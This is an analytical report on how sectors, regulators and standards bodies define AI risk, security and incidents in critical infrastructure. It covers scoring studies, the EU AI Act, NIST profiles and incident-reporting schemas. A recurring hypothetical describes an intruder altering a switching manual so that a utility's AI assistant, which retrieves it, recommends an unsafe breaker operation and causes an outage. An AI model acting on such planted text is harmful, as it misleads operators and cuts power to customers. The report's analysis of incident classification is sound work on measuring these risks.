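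A lawyer applying the AI Act might find a risk that neither of them had recorded. Suppose the adviser sometimes has to recommend which customers to cut off, and it regularly picks the same poor districts. The lawyer could investigate this as discrimination even if unmet demand and deaths stayed the same.

NIST's cybersecurity definition covers accidents as well as attacks, whereas the definition of likelihood in GAO's audit fits attacks much better than accidents.

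Other differences are only in wording. A data scientist's "false negative" and a control room's "missed alarm" can both be false-safe errors. Teams that count these over the same demands will get the same rate, whatever they call the errors.

### Three meanings of "security" in one utility

The opposite problem, one word for several quantities, is harder to notice. Cybersecurity teams use "security" to mean protection against deliberate attack, while grid planners use it to mean the grid's ability to survive the sudden loss of equipment. The double-outage test's developers meant the planners' sense when they warned against using the test in place of a full security analysis. NERC, the North American grid regulator, replaced "security" in this sense with "operating reliability" after the attacks of September 2001, because people had begun to associate "security" with protection against terrorism.

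Engineers who design protective relays use "secure" in a third sense. They call a relay secure if it doesn't disconnect healthy equipment, and dependable if it disconnects faulty equipment. A relay that never operates is therefore perfectly secure but provides no protection.

| Term | Who uses it | Meaning | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Cybersecurity team | Protection against attack | Attack success rate |
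| Security | Grid planner | Survival of equipment outages | Number of single outages that overload a line |
| Security | Relay engineer | No needless disconnections | False trips a year |
| Reliability | Equipment engineer | Working as required for a given time in given conditions | Failures per hour |
| Reliability | NERC | Enough supply, and survival of sudden disturbances | Expected unserved energy, among others |
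| Robustness | Machine-learning researcher | Often, resistance to altered inputs | Accuracy under attack |
| Robustness | Lawyer applying the EU AI Act | Tolerance of errors, faults and inconsistencies | Accuracy with faulty or missing data |

Suppose a vendor advertises an AI tool that "improves grid security" by adjusting relay settings, citing a fall in false trips from ten a year to four. That is a real improvement, but it would not reassure a buyer who wanted to know whether an intruder could manipulate the tool. The same settings might also make relays slower to react to real faults.

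The word "robustness" can hide an even larger gap. The AI Act covers manipulated inputs under cybersecurity, while many researchers treat resistance to them as the main test of robustness. In experiments by Hoque and colleagues, a grid-attack detector scored 0.88 on recordings made later than its training data and 0.34 against the strongest attacker they tested. A vendor could truthfully report either figure as a robustness score.

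Safety and reliability can conflict. A boiler controller that shuts down at the slightest sign of a fault is safe but unreliable. A chlorine controller that follows its specification perfectly for ten years is reliable, but it is unsafe if the specification allows too much chlorine.

### One incident in four records

Suppose an intruder alters one line of a switching manual at a European utility. During the evening peak, the utility's AI assistant retrieves the manual and recommends opening a circuit breaker that should stay closed. An operator follows the advice. A neighbouring power line overloads, relays disconnect it, and 5,000 customers lose power for 30 minutes.

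| Who | What they would record | What they would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Security team | A break-in to the document store, the account used and the altered file | The size of the outage and why the operator accepted the advice |
| Safety engineer | An unsafe recommendation, a failed human check, relays that worked and no injuries | How the intruder got in and whether they could return |
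| Grid operator | A switching error, an overload and 2,500 lost customer-hours | The assistant and the altered manual |
| AI compliance officer | The system's legal class, its logs, the arrangements for human oversight and whether the law requires a report | The intruder's route and the lost customer-hours |

The security team has to choose a label for the attack. Thapa and colleagues, who use a similar scenario, list five that could each fit part of it: prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads), data poisoning, supply-chain compromise, model misuse and operator deception. A scheme based on the stages of a system's life would divide the same event among data integrity before deployment, integration during deployment and monitoring afterwards. Under the three categories that CISA gave the sector agencies, the event is an attack on an AI system if someone discovers the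 alteration, but otherwise looks like a failure of design or implementation.

The safety engineer must decide whether to count the attack in the assistant's failure rate. Two accidental failures in 1,000 demands give a rate of 0.2 per cent, and including the attack raises it to 0.3 per cent. The higher figure describes what happened but is a poor forecast, because the intruder may never return or may attack repeatedly.

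For the grid operator, the event adds 18 seconds to the year's SAIDI if the utility has 500,000 customers. The cause may be recorded as human error, since a person gave the switching instruction.

The compliance officer might conclude there is nothing to report. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Engineers restored the power in half an hour, so the disruption was reversible.

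These differences would distort any national count. In a hypothetical year with 140 unsafe recommendations, 10 come from altered documents and cause outages, 90 come from altered documents but operators reject them, and 40 come from out-of-date documents and cause outages. Security teams that detect every intrusion would report 100 incidents, grid operators 50, and safety engineers 140, while compliance officers might report none. Each group has counted correctly, and the 10 outages caused by altered documents appear in the first three sets of records, but an analyst can't pick them out unless the records share an identifier.

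### What operators have reported

In June 2024, a Georgetown workshop described by Crichton and colleagues brought together officials, researchers and companies, with the communications, information technology, water, energy and finance sectors represented. Participants said they struggled to distinguish AI safety from AI security, two fields that developed separately. A company needs to know which it is dealing with because NIST has one risk framework for AI and another for cybersecurity. Biased credit scoring, for example, could fall under either or both, because credit decisions are a critical function of a bank.

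Participants found incidents just as hard to classify. Companies know how to report a cyber incident, but it was unclear to whom, if anyone, they should report an AI failure with no attacker. Some participants wanted formal reporting requirements, while others preferred informal channels such as public databases.

Responsibility for AI risk was unclear inside companies too. One participant called it a "hot potato" that senior executives passed around. Some firms had appointed a chief AI officer, and others had given the job to a chief resilience officer. Most often, firms split it among several executives or added it to an existing executive's duties, usually the chief data officer's. This probably affects the vocabulary, because a data officer and a security officer will tend to describe the same system in their own profession's terms.

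The available guidance overlaps but is inconsistent. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks each have a group of activities called "protect", but its AI framework doesn't. An operator can borrow protective measures from the cybersecurity framework, but these may not address weaknesses specific to AI. Privacy and cybersecurity rules also vary between US states, and international companies must follow foreign law as well.

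The workshop also found that pass-or-fail rules conflict with systems that behave probabilistically. For example, a rule might forbid an assistant from ever recommending an action that overloads a line. An assistant that breaks this rule on average once in 10,000 demands has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test of 100 demands, but only a 37 per cent chance of passing one of 10,000. A compliance officer may therefore record "compliant" where an engineer records "1 in 10,000", and a longer test could reverse the officer's answer even though the assistant has not changed.

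Crichton and colleagues conclude that operators need a culture of reducing the likelihood of harm instead of working through a checklist. That seems right. Rules that demand certainty are an obstacle to this, but regulators can still make pass-or-fail decisions. For example, the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 turn a probability into a threshold that equipment either meets or doesn't.

These findings show what people in several sectors found difficult, and different participants repeatedly raised the main themes. The workshop, which Microsoft funded, didn't measure how often the confusion led to a wrong decision.

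### The Internet Security Alliance study

Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, went further in August 2026, writing that there is no common vocabulary or risk taxonomy (an agreed set of categories) for AI systems. He said that an AI system's classification can depend on which industry, government body or supplier is describing it. In his view, this makes it hard to set uniform requirements, to compare evidence from different organisations and to share information that others can use.

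The alliance based this on reports from security chiefs in defence, energy, health care, finance and information technology. Clinton says each report answered the same four questions about gaps in policy, general remedies, remedies for that sector, and governance. The alliance then fed the reports into AI tools, which identified eight areas where the sectors' problems were "virtually identical".

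That method may overstate the agreement. A language model asked to find common themes can give different complaints the same name, and Clinton doesn't describe any check by people who had read the original reports. He also gives no example of a system that two sectors classified differently.

The reports draw on few people. The Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026) is based on one presentation by a cybersecurity vice-president at GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, and on the discussion that followed. It describes customers who work under different rules in different jurisdictions and supports international standards, but it doesn't mention the lack of a common vocabulary. The presenter for the alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the IT Infrastructure Sector* (2026) was head of strategy at the services company Kyndryl. The presenter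 for the alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) was the security chief of the contractor Leidos, who also chairs the alliance's board.

The alliance also has a stake in the result, because a gap that every sector shares supports its case for one policy across sectors, with incentives for companies in place of most mandates. Still, its finding is consistent with what the workshop heard in 2024 from a partly different group of sectors. The two sources together make it very likely that the problem is real, but they give little idea of its size.

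### People who share a scoring system still disagree

Researchers have measured disagreement much more carefully for ordinary software flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to each score four flaws of common types from written descriptions. The participants had used the system for six and a half years on average.

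The Scope metric in CVSS records whether a flaw in one component can affect resources beyond that component's security boundary. The researchers compared users' answers for five flaws, and for each one about 60 per cent chose "unchanged" and 40 per cent chose "changed". Two users picked at random would therefore agree 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had answered by tossing a coin.

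The choice of Scope value can change how urgently a company acts. For example, a flaw might let a remote attacker with an ordinary account easily gain complete control of a program. Under CVSS 3.1, that flaw scores 8.8 ("high") if Scope is unchanged and 9.9 ("critical") if Scope is changed.

Some disagreements came from different readings of ordinary words. One flaw in Adobe Acrobat allowed an attack through a malicious PDF. About 60 per cent of users called the attack "local", the answer given in the official examples, and 40 per cent called it a "network" attack. One participant wrote that the PDF "comes from the network", while another argued that arrival by email didn't make it a network attack. Asked separately what "availability" meant, 57 per cent included the availability of data, although the official guidance limits the term to the performance and operation of the affected component.

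When 59 of the users scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68 per cent of them gave different severity ratings. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documentation were more accurate. Over 30 per cent of the users had never read it.

CVSS measures severity, and the organisation that maintains it warns against using it to measure risk. Even so, 56 per cent of the users included it in their risk assessments. Most considered it inconsistent, but 80 per cent found it useful.

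A risk score can depend more on the scoring system than on who does the scoring. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement between them. CVSS rates severity. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization recommends how urgently to act, and the Exploitability Index uses machine learning to estimate the likelihood of attack.

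Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* that only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Unrelated rankings would have had about 0.5 flaws in common on average, so the rankings were somewhat related. But a company that could fix only 100 flaws would have chosen very different ones depending on the system it used.

Hellsten and colleagues ran their own comparison on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian grid network that attackers disrupted in 2015. They again found wide disagreement among the scores, even between two versions of CVSS. Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which owns one of the four systems they compared. That would be a reason for caution if they had ranked the systems by quality, but it matters less for a finding that the scores differ.

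The difference between severity and likelihood is especially clear in grid equipment. EPSS gives flaws in substation devices very low probabilities of exploitation, which Hellsten and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to make money from attacking such devices. A flaw with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of exploitation every 30 days has about a 1.2 per cent chance over a year. An office security team might leave that flaw until last, but a grid engineer might fix it first because it could black out a city and a hostile government wouldn't need to profit from using it.

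These studies tested people and systems on conventional software flaws, so they don't show how often people would disagree about AI risks. People could well disagree more about AI risks, since a corrupted manual may involve no software flaw to score.

### Classifying systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business uses of AI under a draft of the law. It judged 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40 per cent. Critical infrastructure was one of the main areas with unclear cases.

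This result measures one group's uncertainty about a draft that lawmakers later changed. To measure disagreement, a researcher would have to give several companies the same description of a grid assistant and compare their answers.

The final law leaves them plenty of room to differ. It lists an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a "safety component" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. One company could argue that its grid assistant performs no safety function because relays and operators protect the grid. Another could argue that such an assistant is a safety component because bad switching advice might cut power to a patient's ventilator.

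Components meant solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, according to the law's introductory text. A model that detects meter readings falsified by intruders could therefore fall outside the high-risk class, while a nearly identical model that detects faulty meters might fall inside it. Both could have the same error rate and cause the same outage. The legal class here depends on intended purpose, so it is a poor substitute for a measured level of risk.

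### The US change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, gave American operators another term to deal with. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in reports, policy documents, websites and letters.

Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems and agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. The order also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days to propose wording for a new legal definition, so the two terms could come to mean different things.

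For now the difference is only in wording, but it is unusually confusing. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The federal term, "Super Intelligence" (SI), is as broad as the legal definition of AI. CISA reads that definition to include ladder logic, so a simple program that starts a pump when a tank runs low counts as SI. An engineer who knows only the industry's meaning could easily assume that a federal notice about SI doesn't apply to a water company's forecasting model.

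Agencies haven't completely switched from "AI" to "SI". NIST has renamed one programme the "SI Program", but the programme's web page still lists a contact for the "AI RMF Team" and has text about using SI under a heading about using AI. Giella found that half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

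A utility in California may therefore call the same model AI when describing it to the state and SI when describing it to a federal agency. The model's failure rate and possible harm are the same under either name, and a one-line note in the company's inventory would solve most of the problem. But an analyst who searches incident reports only for "AI" could miss federal reports written after September 2026 and conclude that incidents had fallen.

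### Do sectors need different terms?

Some of the variety in how sectors describe AI risk is useful. Clinton writes that the sectors "diverge on consequence rather than diagnosis". In energy, a failure threatens physical safety and continuous service; in defence, secrets and national security; in finance, confidence in the whole system; and in health, patients' safety and access to care. Information technology companies are different because the other four sectors often depend on them.

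On this view, a single vocabulary could do damage. If a bank and a hospital both had to rate incidents as "minor", "moderate" or "severe", the bank would give a frozen payment system the same label as the hospital gave an overdose, and a reader might take them for equal harms. Crichton and colleagues point out that many uses of AI are so specialised, and overlap so little between sectors, that a common way of managing their risks is hard to apply.

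The argument is persuasive for measures of harm, because a shared name wouldn't make customer-hours and years of healthy life comparable. It explains much less of the confusion about causes and failures. The people who disagreed about Scope were applying the same rules to the same flaw, and all three meanings of "security" can come up in one control room.

A hospital and a utility could use the same terms for the first part of an incident and their own terms for its consequences. Both could record that an assistant retrieved an altered document and gave unsafe advice, and whether a person caught the mistake. The hospital would then add the harm to patients, and the utility would add the lost customer-hours. An analyst could count how often altered documents led to unsafe advice in both sectors without treating a wrong dose and a blackout as equally severe.

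Even with those shared terms, figures from different sectors would be comparable only if the records included the conditions people worked under, such as the time available. A doctor with ten seconds to decide and a maintenance planner with a week may both catch 80 per cent of bad advice, but the doctor's task is much harder. Relying on written definitions alone is also risky. CVSS officially defines "availability", yet most of the professionals in Wunder and colleagues' survey got it wrong. Before regulators use new categories to compare sectors, they could ask a security analyst, a safety engineer and a grid operator to classify the same 50 incidents independently, and see how often their answers match.

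## Attempts to build shared definitions

Standards bodies write glossaries so that people use the same words. NIST also writes profiles, which adapt a general risk framework to one sector or technology. Other groups design common incident records, so that everyone who reports a failure records the same kinds of facts. Each approach helps, but none yet gives an analyst everything needed to compare failure rates between sectors.

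### Glossaries

The main international glossary is ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI concepts and terminology. It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework takes its definition from a different ISO/IEC document, which requires this only under "a variety of" circumstances. The first definition is too strict for any real system to meet, while the second is so loose that a vendor could make almost any system qualify by picking the circumstances.

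Neither definition specifies a test, so a vendor whose grid-attack detector scores very differently on different tests could still choose which score to call robustness. A buyer could prevent this by specifying the test data, the assumed limits on an attacker and the lowest acceptable score in the contract.

Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* presents a draft standard for incident reports that defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm. This definition, adapted from ISO/IEC 22989, has a similar gap, because it leaves unclear whether repeated failures with the same cause count as one event or several. If an assistant reads an outdated manual and gives the same bad advice 40 times in a month, one engineer might record a single event and another might record 40. Over 100,000 demands, the first engineer would calculate a failure rate of 1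 in 100,000 and the second a rate of 1 in 2,500.

In December 2023 Elham Tabassi, then a senior technology official at NIST, said the agency was putting agreement on terms ahead of developing metrics, according to Defense One's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development*. Her example was "bias", which may mean different things in health care, finance and self-driving cars. There is a good case for that order, since two laboratories can't compare measurements of bias if they define it differently. But people often discover their disagreements only when they try to apply a definition, as users of CVSS did with "Scope".

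On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning, with comments open until 18 December. It classifies attacks by learning method, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and includes a new index of attacks on agents. If vendors described their tests in these terms, a utility could see whether an attack success rate of 2 per cent came from an attacker who knew the model's inner workings or from one who could only send it inputs. The utility would still have to ask how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

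### NIST's profile for critical infrastructure

A profile can be more useful than a glossary because it can connect a term to something an operator does. Sheh and Stanley's concept note of 7 April 2026 began work on a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. One of its aims is "harmonizing and bridging definitions" so sectors can work together more easily. Harmonizing would mean agreeing on one definition, while bridging would mean explaining how different definitions relate. The note doesn't indicate which terms need harmonizing and which need bridging.

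The profile will direct operators to risk management practices "to consider" and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. For now, NIST mainly wants to learn from operators how they use AI, which existing policies are hard to apply to it, and where they find confusion, contradiction or ambiguity. Operators can join a community of interest to comment on the work.

NIST had not published a draft of the profile by early December 2026, so there were no metrics to assess. In the concept note, NIST promises "measurable steps" but names no metric. It does list properties that infrastructure needs, including deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of collapsing).

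A measurable version of graceful degradation might require a pump-monitoring tool to stop giving advice within ten seconds of losing a sensor. If the tool passed 300 varied tests without a failure, the operator could be reasonably confident that it would fail no more than about 1 per cent of the time. The ten-second limit would depend on the plant's needs, so a gas network might need a different one. A profile could specify the form of the test and let each sector set the time limit.

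NIST's related profile for AI and cybersecurity suggests how long this may take. ExecutiveGov reports that it began with a concept paper in February 2025, followed by a workshop and several months of meetings. The preliminary draft appeared that December and drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). At the same pace, a preliminary draft of the infrastructure profile would appear around February 2027. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes of a workshop on the cybersecurity profile's preliminary draft.

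The concept note for the infrastructure profile builds on version 1.0 of NIST's AI framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) invited comments on version 2.0, which has "SI" in its name instead of "AI". If version 2.0 changes a definition, the profile will have to change too.

Operators will be free to ignore the finished profile, as they are with NIST's other profiles. When NIST (2026) revised its cybersecurity profile for semiconductor manufacturers in December, one of the main changes was to clarify that it was voluntary and non-regulatory. A buyer can still bind a vendor to a voluntary profile by copying it into their contract. A large utility can insist on that, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

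### What counts as an incident

Under the EU AI Act, a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sets a much lower threshold. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) counts any disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to it, even indirectly. It classifies an event that could plausibly have led to such harm as an AI hazard. The draft ISO/IEC standard uses "incident" for both harm and near misses.

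In the earlier hypothetical year with 140 unsafe recommendations, 50 caused short outages and operators rejected the other 90. If nobody suffered serious harm, the definitions would give these totals:

| Definition | Infrastructure disruption that counts | Near misses | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Serious and irreversible | Excluded | 0 |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Any | Recorded separately as hazards | 50 incidents and up to 90 hazards |
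| Draft ISO/IEC 25870, "AI incident" | Any that causes harm | Included | Up to 140 |

The EU threshold keeps regulators from being overwhelmed by reports of brief outages. It also means they would not learn about the 90 rejected recommendations, which are the best evidence of how often people catch the assistant's mistakes.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the EU's obligations for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new timetable covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act. The duty to report serious incidents is outside those sections, in Article 73, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. A utility's supplier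 therefore seems unlikely to have a workable duty to report before December 2027, but should get legal advice before relying on that reading.

Even then, the reports may not produce public statistics, because no authority has to combine or publish them, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Outside the EU, they found only two AI-specific reporting laws as of May 2026, in California and New York, and New York's doesn't take effect until 2027. Both apply only to extreme events and to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. If an AI system's bad recommendation caused a blackout in Texas, the utility might have to report the blackout to its electricity regulator, but no AI law would require it to report the recommendation.

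### What the records contain

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They thought an incident record should contain 26 facts, but only five of these had a field in both databases: an identifier, a title, a date, the developer and the deployer. Neither database had a field for the software version, the severity or the cause. Agarwal and Nene, who work for Indian government institutions, proposed a schema with fields for all 26 facts, plus four about the person submitting the report.

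The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It overlaps heavily with the Indian schema:

| Information | OECD framework | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Mandatory | Yes |
| Severity and type of harm | Mandatory | Yes |
| Cause, or the AI system's role | Mandatory | Yes |
| Supporting material or source | Mandatory | Yes |
| Details of the submitter | Mandatory | Yes, but not published |
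| Date and location | Optional | Yes |
| System name, version and purpose | Optional | Yes |
| Developer and deployer | Optional | Yes |
| Sector and people affected | Optional | Yes |
| Amount of harm | Optional | No |
| System's level of autonomy | Optional | No |
| Breadth of deployment | Optional, in broad bands | No |
| Number of systems in use | No | No |
| Hours in use, or number of demands | No | No |

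The AI Act's definition sets a threshold for which incidents count, without specifying what a report should record. Its four kinds of harm closely match the OECD's, so an analyst could sort EU reports and OECD records into the same broad groups: people's health, infrastructure, legal rights, and property or the environment.

Two records with the same fields can still be hard to compare. On Agarwal and Nene's severity scale, "minor interruptions" are low and "regional outages" are moderate, but no number of customers or minutes separates them. The half-hour outage caused by the altered switching manual affected 5,000 customers and could be either. It could also fit several incident types, because a "security breach" led to a "faulty AI decision", which led to a "network disruption". Agarwal and Nene list four causes: misconfiguration, predictive maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities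 and human-related errors. A demand forecast that simply goes wrong in a heatwave doesn't clearly fit any of them.

What counts as an AI incident is also disputed. Agarwal and Nene criticise AIAAIC for listing smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, since no AI application caused it. But under the OECD's wording, the smog could arguably count as environmental harm that AI development indirectly led to.

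The OECD asked ISO and IEC to turn its framework into an international standard, and ISO/IEC 25870 is the result. As of May 2026, the working draft had 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. Garris, the standard's editor, says it doesn't cover who must report an incident, when, or to whom. Two countries could adopt the same form and still get very different totals if one requires reports of near misses and the other doesn't.

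### The missing denominator

To calculate an incident rate, an analyst has to divide the number of incidents by some measure of use. The closest measure in the OECD framework is "breadth of deployment", which ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. Suppose ten utilities use assistant A, 300 use assistant B, and each utility asks for 5,000 recommendations a year. Both assistants might count as "broad deployment", even though B receives 30 times as many requests.

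| | Incidents a year | Recommendations a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Assistant B | 30 | 1,500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

A regulator with only the incident records would investigate B first, although A fails ten times as often.

Adding a field for the number of recommendations wouldn't fully solve this, because a utility with no incidents never fills in the form. Its 5,000 safe recommendations would be missing from the total, and the rate would look too high. The denominator has to come from a regular count of all systems in use. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems. These registers usually describe a system's purpose, inputs and techniques, so they would also need a figure for how much each system is used. New York's twice-yearly reports from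 utilities would be a natural place to collect it.

Until such counts exist, Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating trends from incomplete data. An analyst first fills in a template: "Among [subjects] that [are exposed to a hazard], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For the grid, this could become "Among switching recommendations that AI assistants make to US grid operators, how many are unsafe and carried out each year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. If incidents rise from 10 to 15 while recommendations rise from 50,000 to 150,000, the rate of incidents per recommendation halves. Mengesha and colleagues would call this "mitigating", even though incidents rose.

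The method works with missing reports as long as the missing share stays the same. If utilities report half of their incidents in both years, the true figures are 20 and 30, and the rate still halves. A new reporting duty changes that share. If it led utilities to report all of their incidents instead of half, reports would double with no change in safety, so an analyst should be very careful about comparing European figures from before and after December 2027.

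The number of database entries is also a poor measure of the number of harmful events, because a single entry can cover thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of such conversations in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, which may often be the case for AI in control rooms.

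### The aviation precedent

Aviation had a similar problem because countries and companies coded accident records in their own ways. In the late 1990s, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US group of government and industry bodies, formed a joint team to write common categories. The team included regulators, accident investigators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' representatives.

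The team's occurrence categories include runway excursion, in which an aircraft veers off or overruns the runway, and controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew flies into the ground or an obstacle while still in control of the aircraft. Each category has a definition and notes on borderline cases. An accident can belong to more than one category, so an engine failure that leads to a loss of control counts under both. Most categories describe what happened rather than who was to blame, which probably made agreement easier.

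These categories let an analyst compare counts of runway excursions in Brazil and France, or follow them over 20 years. Calculating rates also requires data on departures and flight hours, which airlines have to record anyway to schedule crews and maintenance.

Aviation also had measurable thresholds. Under ICAO's rules, an injury counts as fatal if the person dies within 30 days, and as serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but different investigators will usually apply them in the same way. The AI Act, by contrast, does not define "serious and irreversible disruption" by a number of hours or customers.

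Companies' incentives differ too. Turri notes that aviation has systematic investigations and lets people report without being identified. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, argues that companies need records of AI accidents to improve their products but fear that those records will expose them to lawsuits. McGregor, whose organisation runs the AI Incident Database, considers security an easier area because companies already cooperate on it commercially. Governments could start with their own failures, since they use a lot of AI.

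Finally, an aircraft type changes slowly, and its operator knows exactly which version it has. A vendor can update a language model overnight, and the same model can behave differently with another utility's manuals and tools. An AI taxonomy could copy aviation's event categories fairly easily, but it would need to describe the system in each event in much more detail.

None of this infrastructure for AI incidents is close to complete. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists information sharing as future work.

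### One vocabulary or a translation?

If regulators imposed a single vocabulary, a vendor that sells to hospitals, banks and utilities could write one set of documents, and national analysts could add up reports without interpreting them. Organisations that work across sectors would get most of the benefit, while an operator in one sector would have to replace words that its staff already understand.

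Switching to shared definitions would burden small operators most. Suppose the switch takes 200 hours of training, relabelling and rewriting procedures, whatever the company's size. That is about 2 per cent of a year's working time for a water company with six staff, compared with about 0.01 per cent for a utility with 1,000. The small company might also have to keep using the old terms with its existing regulator, and its new records might not be comparable with its old ones.

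A public body could instead publish tables that translate between sector vocabularies. Translating directly between every pair of the 16 US infrastructure sectors would take 120 tables, but translating each sector's terms to and from a common reference would take only 16, so even this approach needs a small shared vocabulary. The public body would pay to write and update the tables, and operators could keep their own terms.

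Small operators would still have work to do. The electricity entry for "security" would need at least three meanings, and a utility without a risk specialist could easily choose the wrong one. It might also need help applying NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a draft guide that encourages organisations to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. The guide is meant for organisations of all sizes, but a six-person water company may have nobody who can estimate the financial loss from a faulty chlorine controller.

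A translation also can't recover facts that nobody recorded. English water companies count only interruptions of three hours or more, so a table could never convert their totals into the electricity industry's minutes. An analyst could do the conversion if the companies kept the start time, end time and number of customers for every interruption. Similarly, a record of an AI model's version, its recommendation, the operator's decision and the number of recommendations that year would be more useful than an agreed label such as "moderate AI incident".

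Whether it is better to adopt a shared term or translate between existing ones seems to depend on how old the term is. Few operators have long-established words for prompt injection or a model update, so adopting NIST's or ISO's terms for these would take little effort. Terms such as "interruption" and "reliability" are built into decades of records, regulations and contracts, so translating them would be easier than replacing them. A small water company could then learn a few new words for its AI system, keep its three-hour rule, and send the raw times with each report for the regulator to convert.
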